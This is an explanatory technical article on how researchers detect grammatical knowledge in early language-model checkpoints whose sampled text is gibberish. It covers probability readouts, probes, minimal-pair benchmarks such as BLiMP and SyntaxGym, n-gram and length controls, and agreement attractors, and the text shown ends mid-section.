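# Testing early language-model checkpoints for competence their output does not show

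## What unreadable output does and does not show

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, start as random values. During training, an algorithm goes through an enormous amount of writing and at each step adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the piece that came next. Developers often save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run the model as it was at the step when the copy was saved.

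Some early checkpoints output random fragments of words, and slightly later ones repeat "the" over and over. This text alone doesn't show whether the network has learned nothing yet about how sentences work or has learned more than its writing suggests, because very little of what the network computes appears in its output.

### From hidden state to text

Models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary holds around 50,000 of them. At each token position the network computes a series of hidden states, one per layer, and a hidden state is just a list of numbers, usually some hundreds or thousands long. The last one, call it y, goes to the readout, a matrix with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying token i's row, w_i, by y gives that token's logit, its raw score. The softmax function then turns all the logits into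 probabilities that add up to one:

z_i = w_i · y

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A program writes text by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the input and running the network again. The program can also divide the logits by a temperature T before the softmax. This raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T, so a temperature below 1 exaggerates differences. At a temperature of 0.3, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes about ten times as likely.

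Samples can hide a grammatical preference that a checkpoint already has. Suppose, as an invented example, that after "The dogs behind the fence" an early checkpoint gives "the" a probability of 0.06, "are" 0.004 and "is" 0.002. The correct verb form is twice as likely as the incorrect one. But "the" is fifteen times as likely as "are", and sampling at a temperature of 0.3 raises that ratio to more than 8,000. Anyone reading the samples will see "the the the" and almost never the verb.

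Readable text also requires many acceptable words in a row. If a model picked an acceptable next word nine times in ten (again an invented figure), it would finish a 20-word sentence without an error only about 12% of the time, and in practice each error would make the following words harder to predict.

Researchers can test a model without using its generated text, either by reading its probabilities directly or by training a probe. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, from the model's frozen hidden states.

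### Where the checkpoints come from

These tests need access to checkpoints, which most companies don't publish. The standard public collection is Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). Each size was trained once on a public English corpus called the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Every model has 154 checkpoints, taken at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000. Within each version of the corpus, all eight sizes were trained on the same text in the same order.

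Three details of Pythia's design matter for testing early checkpoints. Each training step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so by step 512 the model has processed more than a billion. There are no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, an inconvenient gap for studying early training. The readout is separate from the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors, so an experimenter can replace the readout without changing that matrix.

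The other main source is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, which also publishes its training data. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 published checkpoints for the OLMo model it examines. The OLMo-2 family runs from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tests 26 checkpoints of each size, the first at step 1,000. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) also starts at step 1,000 for OLMo2-7B, but at step 0 for Pythia and OLMo3. A study that starts at step 1,000 has no untrained baseline and may well miss the part of training when output is least readable.

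### Word frequencies come first

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) trained five small models of the GPT-2 design from scratch and sampled text from them during training, at a temperature of 0.3. At step 0, the prompt "This is" led to strings like "gush liqueur Defense trophies Jakarta". By step 100, "the", commas and periods made up 99.8% of the tokens. By step 1,000, the models were repeating stock phrases, and 86.5% of their completions contained "of the first". Around step 10,000, they mostly wrote coherent sentences, such as "This is a great way to make a difference in your life."

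"Unreadable" covers several quite different conditions. A string of random tokens reflects no training at all, while a string of "the" and commas reflects a model that has learned which tokens are common. If a model has no usable information about the context, about the best it can do is give each token a probability that matches how often it appears.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *The Direction of Ignorance* that a single direction in a trained model's readout encodes the frequencies of all the tokens. Passing that vector through the readout and the softmax gives roughly the frequency distribution of the training text. In Pythia, the direction is absent at step 0. The error in recovering frequencies from it then falls by a factor of ten within a few hundred steps, at every size they tested from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

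Their decomposition also explains how unreadable text and a correct preference can coexist. They split the last hidden state into a part along the frequency direction, with strength λ, and a remainder that depends on context, y_context. If f_a and f_b are the frequencies of two tokens a and b, the difference between their logits is then approximately

z_a − z_b ≈ λ log(f_a / f_b) + (w_a − w_b) · y_context

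When the first term is large, samples consist mostly of common words, almost regardless of the second term. But if a and b are equally common, the first term is zero, and which one is more likely depends only on the context.

There is unusually good evidence that language models learn token frequencies first and longer patterns later. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained two Transformers (the design behind current language models) and two LSTMs (an older design that reads one token at a time). At each saved checkpoint, they measured how far the models' predictions were from those of two simple predictors. The unigram predictor uses only the frequency of each token, and the bigram predictor uses only the previous token, or the tokens on either side for models that read in both directions. All four models moved towards the unigram predictor and then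 away from it, came closest to the bigram predictor some time later, and then moved away from that too. For example, an LSTM's predictions for the rare word "lollipop" moved towards its raw frequency, even though this was worse than random guessing. Random guessing does better here because it gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which for "lollipop" is higher than its frequency.

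Chang and colleagues extended the comparison to sequences of up to five tokens. Their models most resembled the unigram predictor at around step 1,000, and later most resembled the two-, three-, four- and five-token predictors, in that order.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) used a different method on Pythia and got a compatible answer in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They generated fake text that had the Pile's token frequencies, or its token-pair frequencies, and no other structure, then measured how well each checkpoint predicted it. Prediction error reached its lowest point between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,024. The rise makes sense if the model had begun to expect structure that the fake text lacked, whereas improvement at all kinds of prediction would not produce it. Error later fell again, which Belrose and colleagues attribute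 to the models learning to pick up patterns within a passage, though their evidence for that is correlational. Changing the random seed made very little difference.

In the broadest study, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 model instances with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two non-Transformer designs. They tried to predict the log-probability each model gave to tens of thousands of words in context from three quantities: the word's frequency, its probability based on five-word sequences, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. In the first phase, the weight on frequency rose sharply. It then fell while the weight on five-word sequences climbed, and after that both leveled off. The same phases appeared in every model. At the peak of the frequency phase,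 the three quantities accounted for 86% to 98% of the variance in log-probabilities, depending on the model.

The timing is much less consistent than the order. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models entered them later. Models trained on about half a million tokens per step generally reached the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, which used two million, so neither the step count nor the token count from one training run reliably predicts the timing in another. The two alternative designs were also small and only briefly trained, so the evidence for the claim about architecture is weaker than the evidence for the claim about size.

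A model in the frequency phase may still have learned more than word frequencies. A figure like 95% of the variance mostly reflects the large differences between common and rare words. The choice between "is" and "are" after a particular subject accounts for a tiny part of the total and could easily fall in the other 5%. But a model can also get many such choices right from word-pair statistics alone, without having learned anything about sentence structure, because "dogs are" is more common than "dogs is".

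### What follows from gibberish

Unreadable output is not by itself evidence that a model has hidden competence, because an untrained network, which has learned nothing, also produces gibberish.

Bayes' rule makes the size of the error clear. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that before seeing any output, someone thinks there is a 0.20 chance that a certain early checkpoint has hidden competence of some well-defined kind. If it does, it will still almost surely write gibberish, with probability 0.95. If it doesn't, it will write gibberish with probability 1.00. Then, after seeing gibberish,

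P(competence | gibberish) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 1.00) = 0.19 / 0.99 ≈ 0.19

The probability of hidden competence falls only slightly, from 0.20 to 0.19. Gibberish would be evidence of hidden competence only if competent checkpoints produced it more often than incompetent ones, and it is hard to think of a reason why they would.

It is also wrong to infer that a model which writes nothing readable must have no competence, since the same calculation leaves a 0.19 probability that it is competent. To bring that down to 0.01, the chance that a competent checkpoint writes gibberish would have to be about 0.04 instead of 0.95, so nearly every model that had learned the relevant bit of grammar would also have to write readable prose. This is implausible because readable prose requires much more than that bit of grammar.

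There is evidence that a model can prefer the grammatical sentence in some pairs before it can write readable text. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, tested small models throughout training on 67 sets of sentence pairs, each pairing a grammatical sentence with a near-copy containing one error. A predictor that used only word frequency scored 0% on eight of these sets, because the erroneous sentence always contained the more common words. Their small GPT-2 model succeeded on four of those eight from the start of training, when such models often just repeat one word. On three other sets that the frequency predictor failed, the model started at 0%, well below the 50% expected by chance, and improved later. The early successes are modest, though better than the model's output would suggest. The models initially relied on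 which words had come before and hardly at all on their order, which falls short of using sentence structure.

### What "hidden competence" can mean

Linguists faced a version of this problem in 1965, when Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes competence as a speaker's idealized knowledge of a language's grammar. Performance is the constrained way that knowledge shows up in actual speech. For example, a tired person may lose track of a long sentence but still know the grammar of English.

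Applying the distinction between competence and performance to a neural network can look like treating it as a person. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf define both without referring to knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They warn that good performance doesn't establish competence and bad performance doesn't rule it out, and they complain that people who study language models almost always remember only the first point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the second with a model that can't answer a test in the required format but may still put the higher probability on the right completion.

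Not everyone accepts the distinction between competence and performance for machines. Hu and Levy, in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), quote the linguist Roni Katzir's view that when language models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". This view has some merit, because a model's readout is part of the model, whereas a human speaker's fatigue is separate from the speaker's grammar. If an experimenter swaps in a better readout and the right answers appear, it is unclear from the phrase "under ideal conditions" whether the swap removed an obstacle or created a different model.

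Researchers who accept the distinction define competence differently. Hu and Levy treat the probabilities a model gives to strings of text as competence and its prompted answers as performance. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) defines competence by a measure based on the network's internal activity. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) reserves the word for knowledge that plays a causal role in doing the task. Two researchers can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a checkpoint is "competent". It's better to ask about four separate claims than to use the single word.

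| Claim about a checkpoint | Test that bears on it | What can produce a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable: a probe can recover the property from the hidden states on new examples, above controls | Probes | Input information that random weights pass along; learning done by the probe |
| Expressed in scores but not in text: the correct option gets the higher score, though samples are unreadable | Sentence-pair scores | Word frequency and common word pairs |
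| Used: changing the information inside the network changes the output accordingly | Causal interventions | Damage to the network that shifts the output for unrelated reasons |
| Elicitable: the behaviour appears after some help | Easier task formats, readout swaps, brief fine-tuning | Ability that the help itself supplied |

False positives are a practical worry. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), classifiers recovered certain remainders of numbers with accuracy well above chance from a randomly initialised Pythia-160M, which had learned nothing. The digits were in the input, and the random weights preserved enough information about them for a classifier to work out the remainders.

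One of the first two claims implies the other. When a model chooses between "is" and "are", the difference between the two logits is (w_is − w_are) · y, which is a linear classifier on the last hidden state, y. If that difference reliably picks the right verb on a balanced set of sentences, a probe of the same form could too, so the information is decodable. The reverse doesn't hold, because a probe can be trained to find the direction in y that best separates singular from plural subjects, while the model's choice depends on the direction its readout has at that step, which may not separate them.

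## Scoring sentence pairs when a model cannot yet write sentences

A checkpoint that writes "the the the" still assigns a probability to any sentence it is given. Targeted syntactic evaluation uses those probabilities to test a model's grammar without having it generate text. The experimenter takes a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, and checks whether the model assigns the grammatical one a higher probability.

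Perplexity, the usual overall measure of a language model, can't show whether an early checkpoint has learned sentence structure. It measures how badly the model predicts real text, token by token, so lower is better. Marvin and Linzen point out in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* that a model can predict many words from common word combinations and subject matter alone, without a robust representation of sentence structure. Perplexity could therefore fall steadily over the early checkpoints only because the model is getting better at using those two cues.

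### How to score a pair

The experimenter runs each sentence through the model and records the log-probability of every token given the tokens before it. Whatever the model would have written instead plays no part. The score of a sentence S with tokens s_1, s_2 and so on is the sum:

log P(S) = Σ_t log p(s_t | s_1, …, s_{t−1})

A pair counts as correct if the grammatical sentence has the higher sum, and accuracy over N pairs is

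accuracy = (number of pairs with log P(S_good) > log P(S_bad)) / N

Choosing at random gives an expected score of 50%. On 1,000 independent pairs, chance typically moves the score by about 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 52% from an early checkpoint is very weak evidence of grammatical competence. Scoring the pairs doesn't train the model, so any competence the test detects was already there.

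Suppose that after "The old bridges" a checkpoint gives "the" a probability of 0.05, "are" 0.004 and "is" 0.003. The model's samples are gibberish because "the" is more than twelve times as likely as "are". But the test compares only "are" with "is". The difference in log probability, log(0.004 / 0.003) ≈ 0.29, is above zero, so the pair counts as correct.

This comparison stops at the verb. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, call it the one-prefix method because both sentences share everything before the critical word. Their standard method scores whole sentences, so the words after the verb count too. If the next word is "safe", the checkpoint might give it a probability of 0.0001 after "are" and 0.00015 after "is". Multiplying these by the verb probabilities gives the incorrect version a higher score, 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁷, although the model preferred the correct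 verb.

Warstadt and colleagues got broadly similar averages on fully trained models whether they scored whole sentences or scored at the critical word. However, one model, Transformer-XL, did much worse on subject-verb agreement when they scored whole sentences. This problem is probably worse for early checkpoints, because their predictions for the words after the critical one are mostly noise. Scoring at the critical word is safer wherever the pair allows it.

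### Why one correct answer proves nothing

The checkpoint in the example may give "are" a higher probability than "is" after every subject. It would then score 50% on a set with 500 plural and 500 singular subjects, but 70% on a set with 700 plural and 300 singular. The 70% score could be mistaken for learning, and adding more pairs in the same proportions wouldn't change it.

Some real models seem to choose between sentences by a fixed preference for one wording. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, the Pythia models with 70 million and 160 million parameters wrongly preferred "He see you" to "He sees you", but correctly preferred "Does he see you?" to "Does he sees you?". The paper suggests that the question is more common in the training text. A fixed preference for "see you" over "sees you" would also produce both results.

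An experimenter can remove a fixed preference by scoring the same two verbs after both subjects and subtracting:

D = [log p(are | bridges) − log p(is | bridges)] − [log p(are | bridge) − log p(is | bridge)]

A preference for "are" that ignores the subject adds the same amount to both brackets, so it cancels in D. Suppose that after "The old bridge" the checkpoint gives "are" 0.0038 and "is" 0.0031. It gets the singular sentence wrong, and its accuracy over the two items is 50%. But D is about 0.29 − 0.20, or roughly 0.08. If D stayed positive on average over many nouns, the noun's number would be shifting the verb scores in the right direction, even though the general frequency of "are" still determined which verb scored higher. Plain accuracy can miss this early sensitivity to agreement, and it can also credit a model that has none. A single pair of nouns isn't enough to show the effect,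 because random weights also make D positive or negative.

### BLiMP and SyntaxGym

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, is the standard collection of sentence pairs. Warstadt and colleagues built 67 sets, called paradigms, of 1,000 pairs each. A program generated the pairs by filling in linguists' templates from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. Twenty people then judged five pairs from every paradigm. Their majority verdict matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and an individual judge matched it 88.6% of the time.

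The paradigms cover 12 areas of grammar. The table gives an example from each, with the percentage accuracy of a 5-gram model (which predicts each word from the four before it), a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, and individual people.

| Area | Correct / incorrect | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
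| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark | 71.9 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself | 64.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Control and raising | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping | 68.5 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs | 70.0 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Ellipsis | …one important book and Stacey cleans a few / …one book and Stacey cleans a few important | 36.9 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
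| Filler-gap | Brett knew what / that many waiters find | 60.2 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle | 79.5 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Island effects | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| Negative polarity items | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 45.5 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 53.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
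| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |

Overall, the 5-gram model scored 61.2% and GPT-2 scored 81.5%. A score therefore supports a claim about sentence structure only if it beats the 5-gram model's, which is above 50% in most areas and almost 80% on irregular forms.

*SyntaxGym* (Gauthier, Hu and colleagues, 2020) presents an online platform for such evaluations. The platform's English tests come from *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020). The 34 suites cover six areas, which *Explicitly Modeling Syntax in Language Models with Incremental Parsing* (2020) lists as agreement, licensing, garden-path effects, gross syntactic expectation, center embedding and long-distance dependencies.

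Each suite includes at least one prediction about surprisal, the negative log-probability of a word or phrase. A garden-path sentence, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", has an opening that invites a wrong reading. "Fell" should therefore have a higher surprisal there than in "The horse that was raced past the barn fell", where the extra words rule out the wrong reading. Some predictions require several inequalities to hold at once, which lowers chance performance below 50%, to 25% for two independent inequalities. Most of the suites are built so that a 5-gram model can't do better than chance, which makes them a stricter test than BLiMP of whether a checkpoint has gone beyond short word sequences.

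### How scores change during training

Models tend to learn BLiMP's paradigms in the same order. Choshen and colleagues represented each checkpoint by its 67 accuracies and correlated these lists across models. Four copies of their smallest GPT-2, started from different random weights, had uncorrelated lists at step 0 and very similar ones by step 10,000. A larger GPT-2 correlated with the small one at above 0.9 at matched perplexity, and the two models mostly agreed on individual pairs as well. Changing the training text affected the order more than changing the random seed did, but this effect shrank during training. *Language acquisition* (2023) also found a consistent order in GPT-2 models, which resembled children's order on the few phenomena tested in both.

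Models might share a learning order only because they share shortcuts, and early in training this largely seems to be the case. Choshen and colleagues built two limited versions of their small GPT-2. One averaged over all the preceding words and ignored their order, and the other did the same with only the last five words. At first, the normal model's pattern of successes matched these two better than it matched any n-gram model. Later it matched the n-gram models better, which do use word order, and the two-word model was the closest. That resemblance then weakened too. Over the same period, the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree overtook sentence length as a predictor of the model's accuracy.

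Some scores fell during training, though the model may not have lost any grammar. In one binding paradigm, a model can score perfectly by always choosing "she" or "he" over "herself" or "himself". Choshen and colleagues' model started well on this paradigm and then got worse, as it would if it had stopped choosing pronouns by their frequency.

Models don't always stop relying on the shortcut, though. *Fifty shapes of BLiMP* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2024) reports nearly flat and perfect curves on the same paradigm. Bunzeck and Zarrieß suspect word frequency as well, since "her" is about 27 times as common as "herself" in a large web corpus.

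Bunzeck and Zarrieß tested 19 checkpoints from each of six Pythia models, along with four small models of their own. An untrained model scored 51%. By the end of training, Pythia scored 65% at 14 million parameters, 75% at 70 million, 79% at 160 million, and 82% at 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion. A much higher score for any of these models would have to come from a selected subset of the paradigms. In the 1.4-billion model, most of the improvement came in the first 4–5% of training, or about 12 to 15 billion tokens.

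More than a fifth of the individual Pythia curves behind these averages fell, oscillated or never recovered from a dip. Sometimes, especially in the smaller models, the score on one paradigm rose as the score on another from the same area fell. Bunzeck and Zarrieß saw this most in filler-gap sentences, subject-verb agreement and binding. A shifting preference for one word over another, regardless of context, would produce this pattern. If a model drifts towards "that" and away from "what" after verbs like "knew", its score rises wherever "that" is correct and falls wherever it isn't, even if the model has learned nothing about either construction. The average of the two curves would stay near 50%.

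*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* covers the earliest part of training in more detail. It follows six Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, over 27 checkpoints, 11 of them at or before step 512. It also covers GPT-2, OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 models. The test is a prompt such as "I love" followed by "books." or "book.". Without the period, the probability of "book" would also include continuations like "book clubs".

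By about 100 million training tokens, near step 48, Pythia's preference for correct forms had begun to grow. It leveled off between 1 billion and 10 billion tokens (roughly steps 480 to 4,800), with correct forms about 30 to 35 times as likely as incorrect ones. GPT-2 went through the same phases on a similar schedule. The OLMo models have no public checkpoints early enough to show when the rise began.

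Step 48 is a poor date for the start of grammar, because the rise in scores there most likely reflects word frequencies and word pairs. Belrose and colleagues' results showed that Pythia is still learning word-pair statistics at that point. The test has only 32 hand-written pairs, and many of them can be solved from the previous word alone, such as "I am" against "I are", or "It depends on us" against "It depends on we".

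The mistakes fit that reading. The models preferred "This book is my" to "This book is mine", which the paper attributes to how common "is my" is. There are also few pairs, and the results on single pairs can be odd. The Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters correctly preferred "Smiles indicate happiness" to "Smiles indicate happy", but the 6.9-billion model did not.

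### Errors that start early and stay

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, studied what happens when word-pair statistics favor the incorrect sentence. They trained a 12-layer model with Meta's OPT design on BabyLM, a 100-million-word corpus meant to be closer to what a child hears, and scored it on BLiMP from step 100 to step 30,800. For each paradigm, they compared the average perplexity of the correct and incorrect sentences over the earliest 30% of checkpoints and over the last 30%.

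The model's preference was right at both the early and late checkpoints in 34 paradigms, wrong at both in 24, and wrong early but right late in nine. It did not go from right to wrong in any paradigm.

Manna and colleagues propose that misleading word pairs bias the model toward the wrong sentence early, and that the evidence against them comes too late and is too weak to correct this. Their main example is the pair "Patrick is irritating to talk to" (correct) and "Patrick is about to talk to" (incorrect). To tell them apart, a model has to detect at the end of the sentence that something is missing after "to" and connect this with a word near the start. But "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does, so a two-word model strongly prefers the incorrect sentence. The filler-gap results show the same effect. The model was right from early on in the paradigms where "that" is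 correct after the verb, but stayed wrong in the matching ones where "who" or "what" is correct.

The explanation is plausible, but Manna and colleagues haven't tested it properly yet. They set aside paradigms where the scores barely differed or the sentences were badly matched, then judged by hand whether word-pair frequencies favoured the correct or the incorrect sentences. The hypothesis fitted 12 of the 14 remaining persistent errors and all 30 remaining early successes. The word-pair counts they quote come from a general corpus of American English, and they had not yet built a bigram model from the BabyLM text.

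Calling the errors "persistent" is also a strong claim for such a short run. At about 33,000 tokens per step, the whole run covered about 1 billion tokens, which Pythia reaches before step 512. The learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, was scheduled to rise for 32,000 steps, so it was still rising when training stopped. The final model scored below the 5-gram model in BLiMP's own comparison. Bunzeck and Zarrieß found that scores well below 50% were common in small models but only occasional in larger ones, mostly in quantifiers and filler-gap sentences. Most of these early errors probably go away with more training and larger models, but a few don't.

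### Controls for word statistics and length

The n-gram baseline is the most important control. Ideally the experimenter trains one-, two- and five-word models on the same text as the checkpoint and scores the same pairs with them. Choshen and colleagues' frequency-only model scored 100% on seven BLiMP paradigms and 98.1% on another, so high accuracy on those eight doesn't show that a checkpoint uses context, let alone structure. The most informative pairs are those that the n-gram models get wrong. If a checkpoint scores above 50% on these pairs, it has learned something beyond what the baseline captures, though it could still be using a longer sequence or a loose association between words.

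A small change to a sentence can affect some models much more than others. When Warstadt and colleagues put an adjective between a determiner and its noun, turning "that man" into "that nice man", accuracy fell by an average of 35 points for the 5-gram model and by only 3 to 5 points for the neural models.

Sentence length needs a separate check because every extra token lowers the summed log-probability. An untrained model with a 50,000-token vocabulary gives each token a probability of about 1/50,000, so each extra token lowers the sum by about 10.8. This is much larger than the 0.29 in the worked example, so an untrained model will nearly always give the higher score to the sentence with fewer tokens. BLiMP matches the number of vocabulary entries in each pair, but this doesn't fully prevent the problem. "Visit" and "drop by" count as one entry each, and a tokenizer may also split two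 single words into different numbers of pieces.

Some researchers therefore divide by the number of tokens. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) and Manna and colleagues both compare log-probability per token. But averaging can favor a sentence that contains a rare word. If the word splits into two tokens and the second is almost certain given the first, the second token raises the sentence's average. The cleanest solution is to keep only pairs whose sentences have the same number of tokens, because the sum and the average then always favor the same sentence. Running the same pairs through the step-0 model will reveal most of the remaining bias.

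Results also need to be reported for each paradigm, because an overall accuracy of 60% could mean scores slightly above chance on every paradigm, or near-perfect scores on those that can be solved using word frequency and chance scores on the rest.

### Does probability measure grammaticality?

One objection to tests based on probability is that they don't measure grammar at all. A sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to write it, and grammar is only part of that. "Sam ran around some glaciers", a sentence generated from BLiMP's templates, is grammatical but very improbable, and a common phrase with a mistake in it can easily be more probable.

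Warstadt and colleagues agree that probability is only a proxy, and one that works only with length and word choice under control. Their reply is that the incorrect version of the glacier sentence is just as odd, so the oddness cancels. If g(S) stands for the effect of grammar on a sentence's log-probability and w(S) for the effect of everything else, then

log P(S_good) − log P(S_bad) = [g(S_good) − g(S_bad)] + [w(S_good) − w(S_bad)]

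and a well-made pair brings the second bracket close to zero.

Comparing sentence scores works well for "that chair" against "that chairs", where only the number of the noun changes. It works much less well when the pair swaps one verb for another. Manna and colleagues cite "Robert has saluted" (correct) against "Robert has gone to" (incorrect). Over the words that differ, a two-word model gives the correct sentence a perplexity of 5,112 and the incorrect one 83.8, mainly because "go" and "to" are so common. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's templates more generally for producing implausible sentences with little structural variety. Sometimes the label is also debatable. "Boast" normally takes no object, but as Warstadt and colleagues note, a spa can boast ten pools.

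The objection is strongest for checkpoints that can't write yet. While a model's scores depend much more on word frequency than on grammar, even a modest difference between two sentences in how common their words are can decide the pair. At that stage, accuracy on argument structure may mostly reflect which verbs are common, while agreement pairs, scored after both singular and plural subjects, come much closer to testing grammar.

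## Testing dependencies that span many words

A model can get "the dogs are" right from word-pair statistics alone, but those statistics stop helping when other words come between the subject and the verb. Linguists call the link between a subject and its verb a dependency, and several things can make one hard to track.

The simplest source of difficulty in subject-verb agreement is the distance between the subject and its verb. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) gives the example "The building on the far right that's quite old and run down is…", where ten words separate "building" from "is". But a short dependency can be harder than a long one. In "The farmer near the parents smiles", only three words separate the subject from its verb, but one is an attractor, a noun whose number differs from the subject's. An intervening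 clause also adds its own verb, so in "The farmer that the parents love swims", a model has to match "love" with "parents" and "swims" with "farmer".

In 2018, Marvin and Linzen used templates to build sentence pairs for each of these cases. They tested an LSTM, a 5-gram model and people. The table gives the percentage of pairs each got right.

| Where the verb is | Correct / incorrect | LSTM | 5-gram | People |
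|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to its subject | The author laughs / laugh | 94 | 79 | 96 |
| After a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles / smile | 57 | 50 | 85 |
| After a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater smile / smiles | 56 | 50 | 88 |
| After an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims / swim | 50 | 50 | 85 |
| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love / loves swims | 84 | 50 | 78 |

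A subject relative clause describes whoever does the action, as in "the officers that love the skater," while an object relative clause describes whoever receives it, as in "the farmer that the parents love."

Like agreement, a filler-gap dependency can span many words. In "I know who the count insulted yesterday", the usual place for the object of "insulted" is empty. This empty place is called a gap, and "who" is its filler. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) explains that neither can occur without the other, and that the same dependency appears in constructions that look quite different, such as "It was these snacks that she ate".

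*Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) describes a test that uses all four combinations:

| | No gap | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | I know that the count insulted the hostess yesterday | I know that the count insulted yesterday (incorrect) |
| Filler | I know who the count insulted the hostess yesterday (incorrect) | I know who the count insulted yesterday |

If a model has learned that gaps need fillers, "yesterday" right after "insulted" should have higher surprisal in the sentence with "that" than in the one with "who". If it has learned that fillers need gaps, "the hostess" should have higher surprisal in the sentence with "who". Each comparison measures surprisal on the same words, so their overall frequency cancels out. An experimenter can lengthen the dependency by adding words between "who" and "insulted".

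### Shortcuts that pass for long-range ability

Imagine a model that always makes the verb agree with the nearest noun before it. It gets every sentence right when that noun has the same number as the subject, as in "The farmer near the parent smiles", and every sentence wrong when the two differ. If m is the share of items in which the nouns match, then

accuracy = m × 100% + (1 − m) × 0%

Suppose a model always makes the verb agree with the nearest noun. On a balanced set, where that noun matches the subject in number in half the items, the model scores 50%, which looks like guessing even though it is following a rule perfectly. If the nouns match in four fifths of the items, it scores 80%, which looks like a decent grasp of long-range agreement. The only way to detect this rule is to report accuracy separately for matching and mismatching nouns.

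Sentences from ordinary text make this problem worse, because most of them are easy. Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a verb is singular or plural from only the nouns before it, and the network was right about 95% of the time on sentences from Wikipedia.

Another shortcut is to make the verb agree with the first noun. This works on many of the sentences where the nearest-noun rule fails, so a test needs items on which each rule fails.

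| Sentence | Verb tested | Nearest-noun rule | First-noun rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farmers near the parent smile | smile | wrong | right |
| The bankers knew the officer smiles | smiles | right | wrong |
| The farmers that the parent loves swim | swim | wrong | right |
| The farmers that the parent loves swim | loves | right | wrong |

Marvin and Linzen's LSTM chose the right verb after an object relative clause 50% of the time on average, but its accuracy varied widely depending on whether the nouns were singular or plural. In sentences containing "that", it was right 83% of the time when both nouns were singular, as in "The author that the minister likes laughs". Its accuracy was 51% with a singular subject and a plural attractor, 50% with two plural nouns, and only 18% with a plural subject and a singular attractor. The LSTM favoured singular verbs in general, and a singular attractor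 strengthened this bias. People's accuracy also varied between conditions, but never fell below 77%.

*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) tracks performance on agreement during training separately for each type of sentence and compares the results with the overall average. It argues that uneven performance across these types may mean that models rely on specific patterns instead of a general agreement rule.

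### Attractors and nonsense sentences

A 2016 study by Linzen and colleagues set the pattern for most later work. They collected about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and trained a small LSTM to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. When no nouns came between the subject and the verb, accuracy barely fell, even at a distance of 15 words. Errors rose much more with attractors, which are nouns in between that differ in number from the subject. For singular subjects, the error rate was 0.4% with no noun in between, 0.7% when the last noun in between was also singular, and 6.5% when it was plural. With four attractors, the error rate reached 17.6%.

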